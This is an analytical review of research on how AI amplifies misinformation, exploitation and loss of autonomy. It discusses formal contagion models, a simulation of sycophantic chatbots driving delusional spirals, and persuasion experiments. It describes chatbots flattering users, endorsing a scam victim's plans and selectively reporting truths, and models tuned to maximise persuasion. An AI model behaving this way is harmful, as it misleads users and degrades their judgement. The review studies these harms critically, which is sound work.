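# Misinformation, Exploitation and Loss of Autonomy: The Evidence on How AI Amplifies Harm

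## What the three harms are and what it means to amplify them

Artificial intelligence (AI) now includes chatbots that answer questions in fluent prose and tools that produce images, voices and video on request. Much of the worry about these systems concerns people's beliefs and decisions. The systems can state or spread falsehoods, be used to exploit their own users or other people, and weaken a person's own judgement. People lied, swindled and relied on bad advisers long before AI existed, so the question is whether AI makes these harms larger, faster or harder to correct, and whether the institutions responsible for dealing with them act in time.

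An invented case shows how the harms can combine. Margaret is 54 and lost her husband in the spring. One night she asks a chatbot how much of her savings the state would cover if her bank failed, and it gives a figure that is far too low. Frightened, she moves some money. She keeps asking the chatbot questions, about the boiler, her sleep, and whether her brother was rude to her at the funeral. It answers at once and nearly always takes her side. By August she is paying monthly for a version that remembers her, and she has stopped ringing her brother. In October a man who has courted her online for some weeks, using messages generated by a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot), sends her a link to a fake trading site. She pastes his pitch into the chatbot and adds that she is excited to be taking charge of her money at last. The chatbot congratulates her, and she sends the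 site £14,000.

The wrong figure for bank deposit guarantees is misinformation, which means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In this case, nobody meant to deceive Margaret. The invented returns on the trading site are disinformation, which is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. The difference matters for assigning blame, but it matters less for Margaret because she holds a false belief either way.

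Her grief and isolation make her vulnerable. A vulnerability is a lasting or temporary condition that makes a person easier to harm or exploit. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* treats it as a matter of degree, with every user vulnerable to some extent and anyone liable to become more so after a bereavement or a crisis. The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower definition in its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which covers age, disability and "a specific socio-economic situation", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A solvent widow of 54 does not clearly fit any of these categories.

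### Two ways to exploit a person

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, often through a weakness or a need. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as unfair. For example, a chess player who exploits a weakness in the opponent's defence does nothing wrong (*Exploitation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

The man who courts Margaret uses AI as a tool. He would be a swindler without it, but it may let him write to more widows in better English. The company behind the chatbot has never singled her out, but it sells subscriptions, and if the features that keep subscribers paying (memory, warmth, agreement) work best on people who have nobody else to talk to, it earns money from her loneliness. The swindler plainly leaves her worse off. The company may not, but it could still be exploiting her, because exploitation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy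 entry explains, can benefit both parties and still be unfair. Margaret may feel less alone. The evidence on companion apps, chatbots built for emotional company, is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the research, cites studies that link heavy use to more loneliness and others in which loneliness fell or did not measurably change. Where users do benefit, the charge of exploitation has to rest on unfairness, which no experiment measures directly.

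A chatbot can learn to give the congratulatory reply without any engineer intending it. Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, then tune it so that its answers suit people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common method, in which developers use people's judgements of answers to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people will rate higher. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. Suppose raters see two replies to Margaret, one that congratulates her and one that lists the marks of a fraud. If they like the first a little better, and the same thing happens over thousands of such pairs, training pushes the chatbot towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. People rate the replies on the spot,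 before the money has gone, so their ratings don't reflect later regret. The process can also become a feedback loop, because ratings of the tuned chatbot's answers may be used in the next round of training. Developers now use other training signals as well, including examples generated from written principles, so the pressure towards sycophancy doesn't necessarily determine how the chatbot behaves.

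### Manipulation and its neighbours

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation that would settle whether that reply manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each runs into counterexamples. If manipulation has to be hidden, the definition excludes nagging and guilt trips, because their targets notice them. Counting any influence that is not rational would include a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body, which few people would call manipulative. A workable compromise is to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion works by offering reasons and evidence the person can assess.

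Many accounts also require a manipulator who intends the effect, which is hard to apply to software. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs instead. An output qualifies if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Under this definition, the reply to Margaret could count even though nobody intended to manipulate her. They concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the medical evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body.

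Margaret's suitor can illustrate how deception, manipulation and coercion differ. Deception causes a false belief, and El-Sayed and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation, so his forged returns are both. If he merely sulks until she pays, he manipulates her without needing to make her believe anything false. Coercion works on a person's options. If he threatens to publish her photographs, he makes her options worse, though her reasoning about them may be sound. This contrast between interfering with someone's reasoning and interfering with their options comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

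Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, as when a surgeon cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Whether nudges manipulate is disputed. Their defenders argue that some framing is unavoidable, since the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a good reply. A man on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Likewise, a chatbot's answer has to have some tone, but that does not justify every tone, least of all one that a company picks because it sells renewals.

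El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, regardless of the result. Outcome harm is the harm that results, in this example the £14,000. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone hears excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and doesn't know that the child is allergic to it.

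The opposite combination, a manipulative process without a bad outcome, is more contested. If a friend used a manipulative trick to keep a woman from going back to an abusive partner, most people would approve on balance but still think an honest method would have been better, if one was available. That preference is the main reason to count process harm as a harm. A sceptic can answer that there is nothing to prevent if nobody ends up worse off, and European law leans that way. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Their own trials measured both process and outcome, and the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

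### What counts as losing autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs, judge what matters and act by their own reasoning and values. Sharma and colleagues looked for its loss in real conversations. Because an ability is hard to see in a chat transcript, they defined a narrower concept, situational disempowerment, as the extent to which a person in a given situation has false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Any one of these is enough. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system's answers might lead her to think the place is degraded scrubland. She might instead know what is there but be pressured in the conversation into ranking economic needs above it, which her own values would not lead her to do. Or she might know and care about the forest but, short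 of time, have the system draft her public comment, and the draft misstates her position.

Under this definition, every false belief is a partial case of disempowerment, so the harms overlap. The definition also depends heavily on a person's "own" values, which nobody observes directly, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. For example, a patient whose doctor controls both the prescription and the explanation could be disempowered, but whether any harm occurs depends on what the doctor does.

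Lost skills are a different matter. Hardly anyone can still navigate by the stars, but because we have satellite positioning, Sharma and colleagues would not count this as a loss. Medicine is a harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Patients may be no worse off while the software is running and correct. But doctors need the same skill to notice when the software has missed a tumour, so losing it starts to become a loss of judgement.

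Deferring to a chatbot does not always mean losing autonomy either. Suppose Margaret knows she panics about money, so on a calm morning she decides to let the chatbot set her weekly budget and to follow it without argument. She is arguably exercising her autonomy. She loses autonomy if the budget stops serving what she wants and she has given up checking it.

There is also simple change of behaviour, such as her no longer telephoning her brother. If she always found the calls a chore, only her habits have changed. But if closeness to her family is among the things she values most, and she stopped calling because the chatbot was easier, her actions no longer match her values. Her telephone records would be the same in both cases.

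### Amplification as a comparison

None of this yet shows that AI has made anything worse. Amplification is an increase in a harm's reach, strength per person, persistence or speed, compared with what would have happened without the AI system. This applies to AI the definition of harm that *Counterfactual harm* (2022) presents as the most widely accepted, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been had the agent not acted. In Margaret's case, we can only guess what would have happened without the chatbot. She might have found the right figure on her bank's website, or asked her brother, who also had it wrong. The suitor might have got the £14,000 with messages he typed himself.

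A formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the comparison explicit. For each pathway *j* by which a harm can come about, the expected harm is the number of attempts *N*, times the probability *P* that an attempt succeeds, times the harm *h* of a success. The contribution of AI is the difference between the two worlds, added up over the pathways:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\mathrm{AI}} P_j^{\mathrm{AI}} h_j^{\mathrm{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

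In an invented example of romance fraud, fraudsters without AI make 1,000 approaches, 1% succeed and each victim loses £5,000, for a total loss of £50,000. With AI, they make 3,000 approaches, 2% succeed and the loss per victim stays the same. The total is then £300,000, so AI has amplified the harm by £250,000. But a rise in one term can also lower another. If the extra approaches make people warier, so that only a third of 1% succeed, the total loss is again £50,000 and AI has not amplified the harm.

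Reach, the number of people a harm touches, corresponds roughly to *N*. Strength per person, how far each belief shifts or how much each victim suffers, takes in *P* and *h*. The remaining dimensions, persistence and speed, involve time, which the formula leaves out. Persistence is how long a harm lasts and how strongly it resists correction; Margaret's wrong figure matters more if she still believes it after a letter from her bank. Speed is how quickly a harm arrives or spreads, which matters because corrections, police and regulators all take time. European officials use a similar list. According to the summary in Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they assess significant harm by its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of those affected, and duration and reversibility. Only speed has no obvious counterpart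 there.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that "without the AI system" could mean a world with no current AI systems or one that lacks only a given company's. If each new model only has to be no more than 5% worse than the last, ten releases can raise the total harm by 63% even though each comparison looks harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing models only with one another for this reason, and a baseline without AI avoids the problem. Both papers also support stating increases in absolute terms, or at least relative to performance without AI, because a percentage alone misleads. For example, a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks is a far greater harm than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

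Whether AI was involved therefore does little to establish whether it amplified a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This is some evidence against a large effect on reach, though it depends on how well anyone can recognise AI-generated content. A high share would not prove amplification, since AI-generated falsehoods might replace human ones. Correlations between heavy AI use and distress do not prove it either, because people who are already struggling tend to use AI more.

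Counts of reported incidents are also an unreliable measure of harm. They are rising, but the databases draw largely on news stories, so the rise can reflect more attention rather than more harm. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that coverage of AI risks differs between countries and, in the United States, with the politics of the outlet. Counts can also be too low, because some victims of fraud are too embarrassed to report it.

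The Centre for Future Generations objects, with some justification, that averages can hide serious harm to a few people. The average effect in a study that combines all kinds of users will be small almost regardless of what happens to the most vulnerable. That is a good reason not to be reassured by a small average, but it doesn't show that the hidden harm exists, and a single tragic case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

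A randomised experiment comes closest to showing what happens both with and without AI, but researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm to measure it. The rest of the evidence has to come from other methods, such as audits, in which researchers put prepared questions to a public system and score the answers.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Under which assumptions would an error or a dependence grow with each round? | Whether real people and systems fit the assumptions |
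| Experiments | Does contact with an AI system change beliefs or choices, compared with a control group? | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it occurs in ordinary life |
| Audits | How often does a public system give false answers? | Who believes the answers or acts on them |
| Records of real conversations | What do people ask for, and what do they get? | What they do next, and what they would have done otherwise |
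| Crime reports | What losses do victims report, and how do offenders use AI? | Unreported cases, and how much AI added |
| Clinical reports and court cases | How can a harm unfold in one person's life? | How common it is, and whether AI caused it |
| Dated official responses | How long was the response lag, the time from a harm's first documented appearance to a given institutional action? | Whether the action worked |

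## Models of how errors and dependence reinforce themselves

Suppose Margaret repeats the wrong figure for deposit guarantees to a neighbour, the neighbour posts it on a money forum, and a year later a developer collects the forum's pages to train the next chatbot. This creates a loop, and whether the error grows or shrinks with each round depends on how many people pass it on, how many look it up, and how much of it ends up in the next chatbot's answers. If researchers can put numbers on these factors, they can use a formal model to calculate which outcome to expect.

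### Errors that come back through training

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, describe this loop with two quantities. One is *e*, the average error in society, meaning how far people's beliefs lie from the truth. The other is *q*, the error in what AI systems produce, on the same scale. With a prime marking the next round, the two evolve as follows:

$$e' = m e + b q, \qquad q' = g q + (1-g) e$$

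$$m = (1-d)(1-u)a, \qquad b = (1-d)u(1-k)$$

Five parameters, all of them fixed numbers, drive the result:

- *d* is checking, the share of error that people get rid of each round by verifying or simply forgetting.
- *u* is reliance on AI, the share of people's information that comes from AI systems.
- *a* is social amplification, the factor by which an error swells as people repeat and reshare it. At *a* = 1 they pass it on at the same strength.
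- *k* is filtering, the share of AI error that somebody removes before it reaches people.
- *g* is the share of older data in each round of training. The rest is fresh material from society, errors included.

So *m* is the uncaught error that people take from one another, and *b* is the uncaught error they take from AI.

Errors grow when *m* + *b* exceeds 1. To see why, start with society and the AI equally wrong, at some level *x*. Retraining leaves the AI where it was, because it mixes *x* with *x*, but society's error becomes (*m* + *b*)*x*. If that is more than *x*, the next retraining pulls the AI's error up, and the higher *q* then feeds back into *e*. For the general case, look for a growth factor λ by which both errors multiply each round. It has to satisfy

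$$(\lambda - m)(\lambda - g) - b(1-g) = 0$$

At λ = 1 the left side equals (1 − *g*)(1 − *m* − *b*), which is negative if *m* + *b* is above 1. For large λ the left side is positive, so the equation has a solution above 1, and errors grow at that rate. If *m* + *b* is below 1, both solutions are below 1 and errors die out. The training share *g* affects how fast errors grow or die out, but not which of the two happens.

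If *a* = 1.4, *d* = 0.2, *u* = 0.3 and *k* = 0 (illustrative values, not estimates), then *m* = 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.784 and *b* = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Their sum is 1.024, so errors grow slowly. With *g* = 0.9, they grow by about 0.7% a round and take about 94 rounds to double. If half of each training set is fresh (*g* = 0.5), growth rises to 1.6% a round. Filtering out 10% of the AI's error lowers *b* to 0.216 and the sum to exactly 1, which is just enough to stop the growth.

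In this example, AI use slows the growth of errors almost to a halt. It would count as amplification only if errors grew more slowly without AI. At *u* = 0, *b* is zero and *m* is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, so errors grow by 12% a round and double about every six rounds. The human network was therefore already unstable without AI.

The conclusion reverses if the baseline is a world where people use the AI just as much but developers never retrain it on what people write. The AI's error then stays fixed at *q*, and society's error settles at *bq*/(1 − *m*), about 1.1 times *q*. Retraining turns this bounded error into a growing one. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to train on forum posts, but the claim that AI amplifies misinformation has to be tested against the first baseline.

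The table keeps *a* = 1.4, *d* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.9 and varies only the reliance on AI.

| Reliance on AI (*u*) | *m* + *b* without filtering | Change in error per round | Filtering needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.120 | +12% | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 1.088 | +5.8% | No amount is enough |
| 0.2 | 1.056 | +2.5% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 1.024 | +0.7% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.992 | −0.2% | None |

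The formulas multiply what people hear from each other by *a*, but not what they hear from AI. So when *a* is above 1, shifting attention from people to AI reduces exposure to the source that inflates errors more. The AI in these equations also makes no new mistakes, because its error is always a mixture of its old error and society's. Real chatbots do make new mistakes, and only the version with a fixed *q* allows for that.

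Bos and Bosi report a result that seems to contradict the table. They find that the filtering needed rises with AI use as long as the human network would be stable on its own, that is, whenever *a*(1 − *d*) is below 1. Their calculus is right, but there is no case for it to apply to. The sum can be rewritten as

$$m + b = (1-u)\,a(1-d) + u\,(1-d)(1-k)$$

which is a weighted average of *a*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *d*)(1 − *k*). The latter is always below 1. If *a*(1 − *d*) is below 1 too, so is the average, at every level of AI use, and society needs no filtering at all. The rising stretch of their formula consists entirely of negative amounts of filtering. Wherever the model does call for some filtering, the required amount falls as AI use rises. They acknowledge that AI use doesn't always push the growth factor in one direction. Still, their policy conclusion, that more dependence on AI demands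 stronger safeguards, does not follow from this part of the model.

In a stable network, AI use can make errors last longer. With *a* = 1, people pass errors on at the same strength and checking removes a fifth each round. A false rumour starts among people while the AI is still accurate. After five rounds, 33% of the rumour is left without AI and only 13% with it (at *u* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.9), because people get some of their information from a source that has hardly picked it up. By round 20 this has reversed, with 1.2% left without AI and 5.8% with it, because the AI's slowly changing training data still contains some of the rumour and the AI keeps passing it back to people. In the terms used earlier, this is amplification of persistence, the clearest kind of amplification that the equations support when all five parameters are fixed.

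A stronger case against AI needs one of the other parameters to change as AI use rises. Bos and Bosi provide a candidate in a second model, in which people choose how much effort to put into checking. Checking is more worthwhile when one's contacts check too, and less so when AI content is both widespread and wrong, since it then takes longer to verify. A network with *a* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.2 is stable without AI, at 0.96. If 30% of information comes from AI and people check as before, the sum is 0.912. If they put less effort into checking and *d* drops to 0.05, the sum is 1.083 and errors grow. This would be a way for AI use to cause errors to grow, but Bos and Bosi assume the drop in checking, and one could just as well assume that a chatbot makes checking easier.

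It is also unclear whether *u* = 0 represents a world without AI. Bos and Bosi count recommender algorithms among the AI systems that people rely on, but they also include the effect of ranking algorithms in *a*. If AI-driven ranking is part of the reason *a* is 1.4, then a network with *u* = 0 and *a* = 1.4 already includes some of AI's effects, and using it as the baseline makes AI look better than it should.

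Who listens to whom doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect how errors behave in the shorter run. In networks where people attend mostly to others like themselves, pockets of error take longer to fade. Where a few large platforms hold most of the attention, errors that start on those platforms have the most influence, so a fixed filtering budget does the most good there.

Bos and Bosi fit none of the parameters to data, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to the real world. Lowering *a* from 1.4 to 1.35 in the worked case makes the sum 0.996, so errors die out. It isn't obvious how anyone would measure *a*, let alone to within 4%.

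The equations are also linear, so doubling an error doubles its effect. Bos and Bosi defend this as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth. Such an approximation can indicate whether small errors start to grow, but not where they end up. People may become more suspicious as a claim gets wilder, and a falsehood eventually runs out of new people to convince. The mathematics therefore doesn't establish the "informational collapse" they describe. Their derivation starts from people averaging one another's beliefs, which can't make anyone more wrong than the most wrong source, so all the growth comes from *a*, which they add separately.

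### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

The feedback loop between one person and one chatbot is more direct and doesn't require retraining the model. Some people have reportedly come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. To explain these cases, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether sycophancy could have this effect even on a user who reasons well. The simulated user is a Bayesian, meaning that she uses the rules of probability to revise her confidence in a claim, based on how likely each new piece of evidence would be if the claim were true or false.

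In their example she is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, which she can't see. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
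3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it gives whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

She starts out 50% confident in the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

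Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a single misleading report takes her from 50% to 60% confidence in the falsehood. To reach 99%, she must hear twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), six in ten reports favour the truth, so the chance of this happening is under 1%. With a fully sycophantic chatbot (π = 1), the chance is one half, because the reports reflect only what she said and carry no information about vaccines. Her first remark is equally likely to favour either view, and each reply that agrees with her makes her a little more likely to voice the same view again. Between these extremes, the rate at which she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood rises with π, and it is already significantly above the impartial baseline when only one reply in ten is sycophantic.

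False information alone could explain this, so another simulation used a chatbot that makes up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer at every level above zero. The extra harm comes from the link between what the user says and what the chatbot tells her.

The first remedy they tested was to forbid the chatbot to say anything false. This helped, but the rate of spirals still rose with π, because the chatbot could choose which truths to report, and checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal that selection. Suppose the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of pointing that way. A factual but sycophantic chatbot will give her a misleading report whenever at least one of them does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). An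 impartial one would do so only 40% of the time.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how sycophantic it is, so she estimates both π and the truth about vaccines during the conversation. She spirals far less often than an unwarned user, but still more often than the baseline when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range the rate declines, because she can soon tell that a chatbot that agrees with everything is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who faces a clever prosecutor. In a well-known result from economics, the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what to investigate, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

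Combining the remedies had an odd effect, as the warned user did worse with the factual chatbot than with the one that makes things up, and her risk was above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect than inventions, so she takes longer to realize what the chatbot is doing.

Even so, the title makes the problem sound worse than it is for the warned user. If her picture of the chatbot is correct, including the range of sycophancy she allows for, probability theory implies that she can end up 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over that range. The unwarned user has no such protection because she reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Most of the dramatic result depends on that assumption. Chandra and colleagues answer that small increases matter at scale,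 and they quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Their answer is fair if one counts only the increase over an impartial chatbot.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot. She never reads a newspaper or talks to a doctor, friends or family. Other evidence would tend to correct her false beliefs, so the simulated rates are a poor guide to real ones. However, people who withdraw from friends and family while they use a chatbot move closer to her situation. Chandra and colleagues leave withdrawal out of the model, though they say a fuller account should explain it. They also chose the parameter values arbitrarily, but report that other values change the overall rates and not the pattern.

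Some evidence from real conversations suggests that people and chatbots influence each other. Agnew (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A version with mutual influence fitted substantially better than one in which influence came mainly from the human. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on people lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier output also strongly influenced its later output, which tended to sustain delusions over long stretches of conversation.

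The simulation omits this last route because its chatbot responds only to the latest opinion, so it may understate how long a delusion lasts once it has entered a conversation. But Agnew's logs come from people who had already shown delusional thinking, so they can't be used to estimate how common such loops are. No one tested whether the delusions would have faded if an impartial chatbot had replaced the original. The better fit is therefore a reason to take the loop seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot is to blame for the delusion.

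### Harm without a bad answer

The factual chatbot shows that a conversation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues more broadly that people who assess AI safety underestimate harms that build up over a history of use, because they look mainly at vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The paper calls this the "trajectory neglect thesis".

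Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement with a friend proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who saw only that reply would pass it. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same story, and if it has a memory, it offers the explanations that the person accepted before. The person may find it harder over time to consider that the friend was just tired.

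Li and colleagues give several reasons why such harm is easy to miss. Unlike a dangerous answer, a gradual change in someone's confidence can't be copied and inspected. Isolation may lead people to use an assistant as well as result from using one. It is also unclear what to measure, over how long and against what baseline. User ratings may be of little help, since Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably.

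The argument that feedback loops matter for chatbots rests largely on an analogy with social media. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. Media researchers also describe "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose content that fits their views and the content shifts those views a little, which then affects what they choose next. A chatbot's answer may likewise partly shape the user's next question.

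Li and colleagues suggest that the loop could be tighter with a chatbot than with a feed. A feed mostly picks among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new reply to the objection a user has just raised. Users also tell it directly what worries them. If it has a memory, it can carry this information from one session to the next, and from a question about work to one about a marriage. Sycophancy could then keep users talking and revealing weaknesses, which a system with a concealed commercial aim could use to manipulate them. Li and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism to test. The studies they cite support separate parts of it, but none shows the whole chain.

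The analogy with social media is the weakest part of the argument. In the outrage study, the approval came publicly from other people and taught users the norms of a group. A private conversation with software has no audience, which may make its flattery more effective, or may make it matter less because the praise brings no standing with anyone. The social media evidence is also mixed. Another study cited by Li and colleagues found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. Even a perfect analogy would therefore imply effects that differ from person to person, rather than harm in general. Li and colleagues accept most of this and say that researchers can use social media as a guide to what to look for.

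A sceptic might also worry that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because any harm found would confirm it and a failure to find harm could be put down to the harm being hard to see. Li and colleagues partly address this by insisting that an assessment must name a specific bad outcome in advance, and that simulated users can't stand in for people when the claim is about distress or dependence. They also don't count every change in a user as harm, since good advice is supposed to change people. The remaining claim, that a test of single answers can't establish that months of use are safe, is modest and seems correct.

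A practical objection is that long studies could delay useful products. Li and colleagues would require much less evidence for a tool that does one isolated task than for a companion that remembers its users for years, and developers could try reversible safeguards in the meantime. The privacy problem looks harder to solve, because detecting a harmful pattern requires someone to store and read a long record of intimate conversations. Li and colleagues recommend consent, limited retention and narrow processing, but a monitor that retains very little data will miss the patterns that develop most slowly.

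### Harms that make other harms worse

Each loop so far has involved a single kind of harm, but in Margaret's story the loops also affected one another. The brother she had stopped ringing might have told her that the trading site was a fraud. In the invented example of romance fraud, using AI doubled the fraudsters' success rate from 1% to 2%. If a victim's isolation also doubled the rate, each factor alone would add one percentage point. If the effects multiplied, the two together would raise the rate to 4%, adding three points instead of two.

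Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies this idea to whole societies. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to cause more total harm than they would have separately. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentration of wealth, and that these will interact and become much worse. The combined harm, in Bales's view, could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance through a lasting dictatorship or a gradual handover of control to AI systems.

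Bales's claim about how harms interact is the one that matters most for misinformation and autonomy. He proposes a general mechanism, in which one harm can weaken society's capacity to respond to others. If AI-generated disinformation leaves people with false beliefs and less trust in reliable sources, they will find it harder to agree on what is wrong, whether the problem is disinformation or something else. Dealing with one harm also uses up money and attention that another needs. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Inequality could also hinder the response by causing unrest that weakens the state and by sheltering the rich, who have the most power to act, from the consequences of not acting.

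Some of these interactions could form loops. Disinformation might damage the economy, the resulting unemployment might leave people alienated, and alienated people might be easier to deceive. Bales points out that such a loop is most worrying when the extra harm shrinks slowly, or not at all, from one cycle to the next. If each cycle adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm. If each adds nine tenths as much, the total is ten times the original, and if each adds as much or more, the total has no limit. As with *m* + *b* in the contagion model, the outcome depends on a number that nobody has measured.

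Bales openly leaves out most of the effects that could counteract these harms, because he wants to explore how things might go badly wrong. Many of the counterarguments are in his footnotes. Dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would limit other harms too. Governments that use AI might become more capable, and language models might help to detect disinformation. He also grants that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, which weakens the first link in the loop above. Interactions that reduce harm, such as extra fraud attempts making people more wary, are as natural as the harmful ones.

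Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and these omissions don't refute that. But because of them, his argument gives no reason to expect the interactions to be harmful overall. To show that they are, researchers would have to compare people or places exposed to two harms with others exposed to only the first, only the second, or neither. They could probably do this for flattery and fraud, but it is hard to see what the comparison group would be for the decline of a state's capacity to govern.

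## Experiments on whether AI can spread false beliefs

The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model became ten points more confident in a falsehood after one misleading report, because the modellers chose numbers that produced this result. Real people may ignore a chatbot, argue with it or look the claim up. To measure how much a chatbot changes their beliefs, researchers ask people what they believe, randomly assign them to different conversations, and then ask again.

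### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments of this kind concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. With the average version of the chatbot, final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven, which took about nine minutes.

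Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of chatting with it. With OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and a conversation moved people by 3.6 points more, a gain of 52%. With the older GPT-4o, the gain was 41%. Because the messages were short, part of the advantage may come from conversations containing more text rather than from the exchange itself. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later, which is still a lot for one short chat.

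Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Tuning after that training had a larger effect. OpenAI tuned two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differently, and their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tuned models for persuasion by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of freely available models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. A small version of Meta's Llama rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need the best model on the market. But the method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, and training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations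 had no measurable effect.

Instructions also made a difference. A model told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than that simple instruction: appealing to the listener's own moral values, and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

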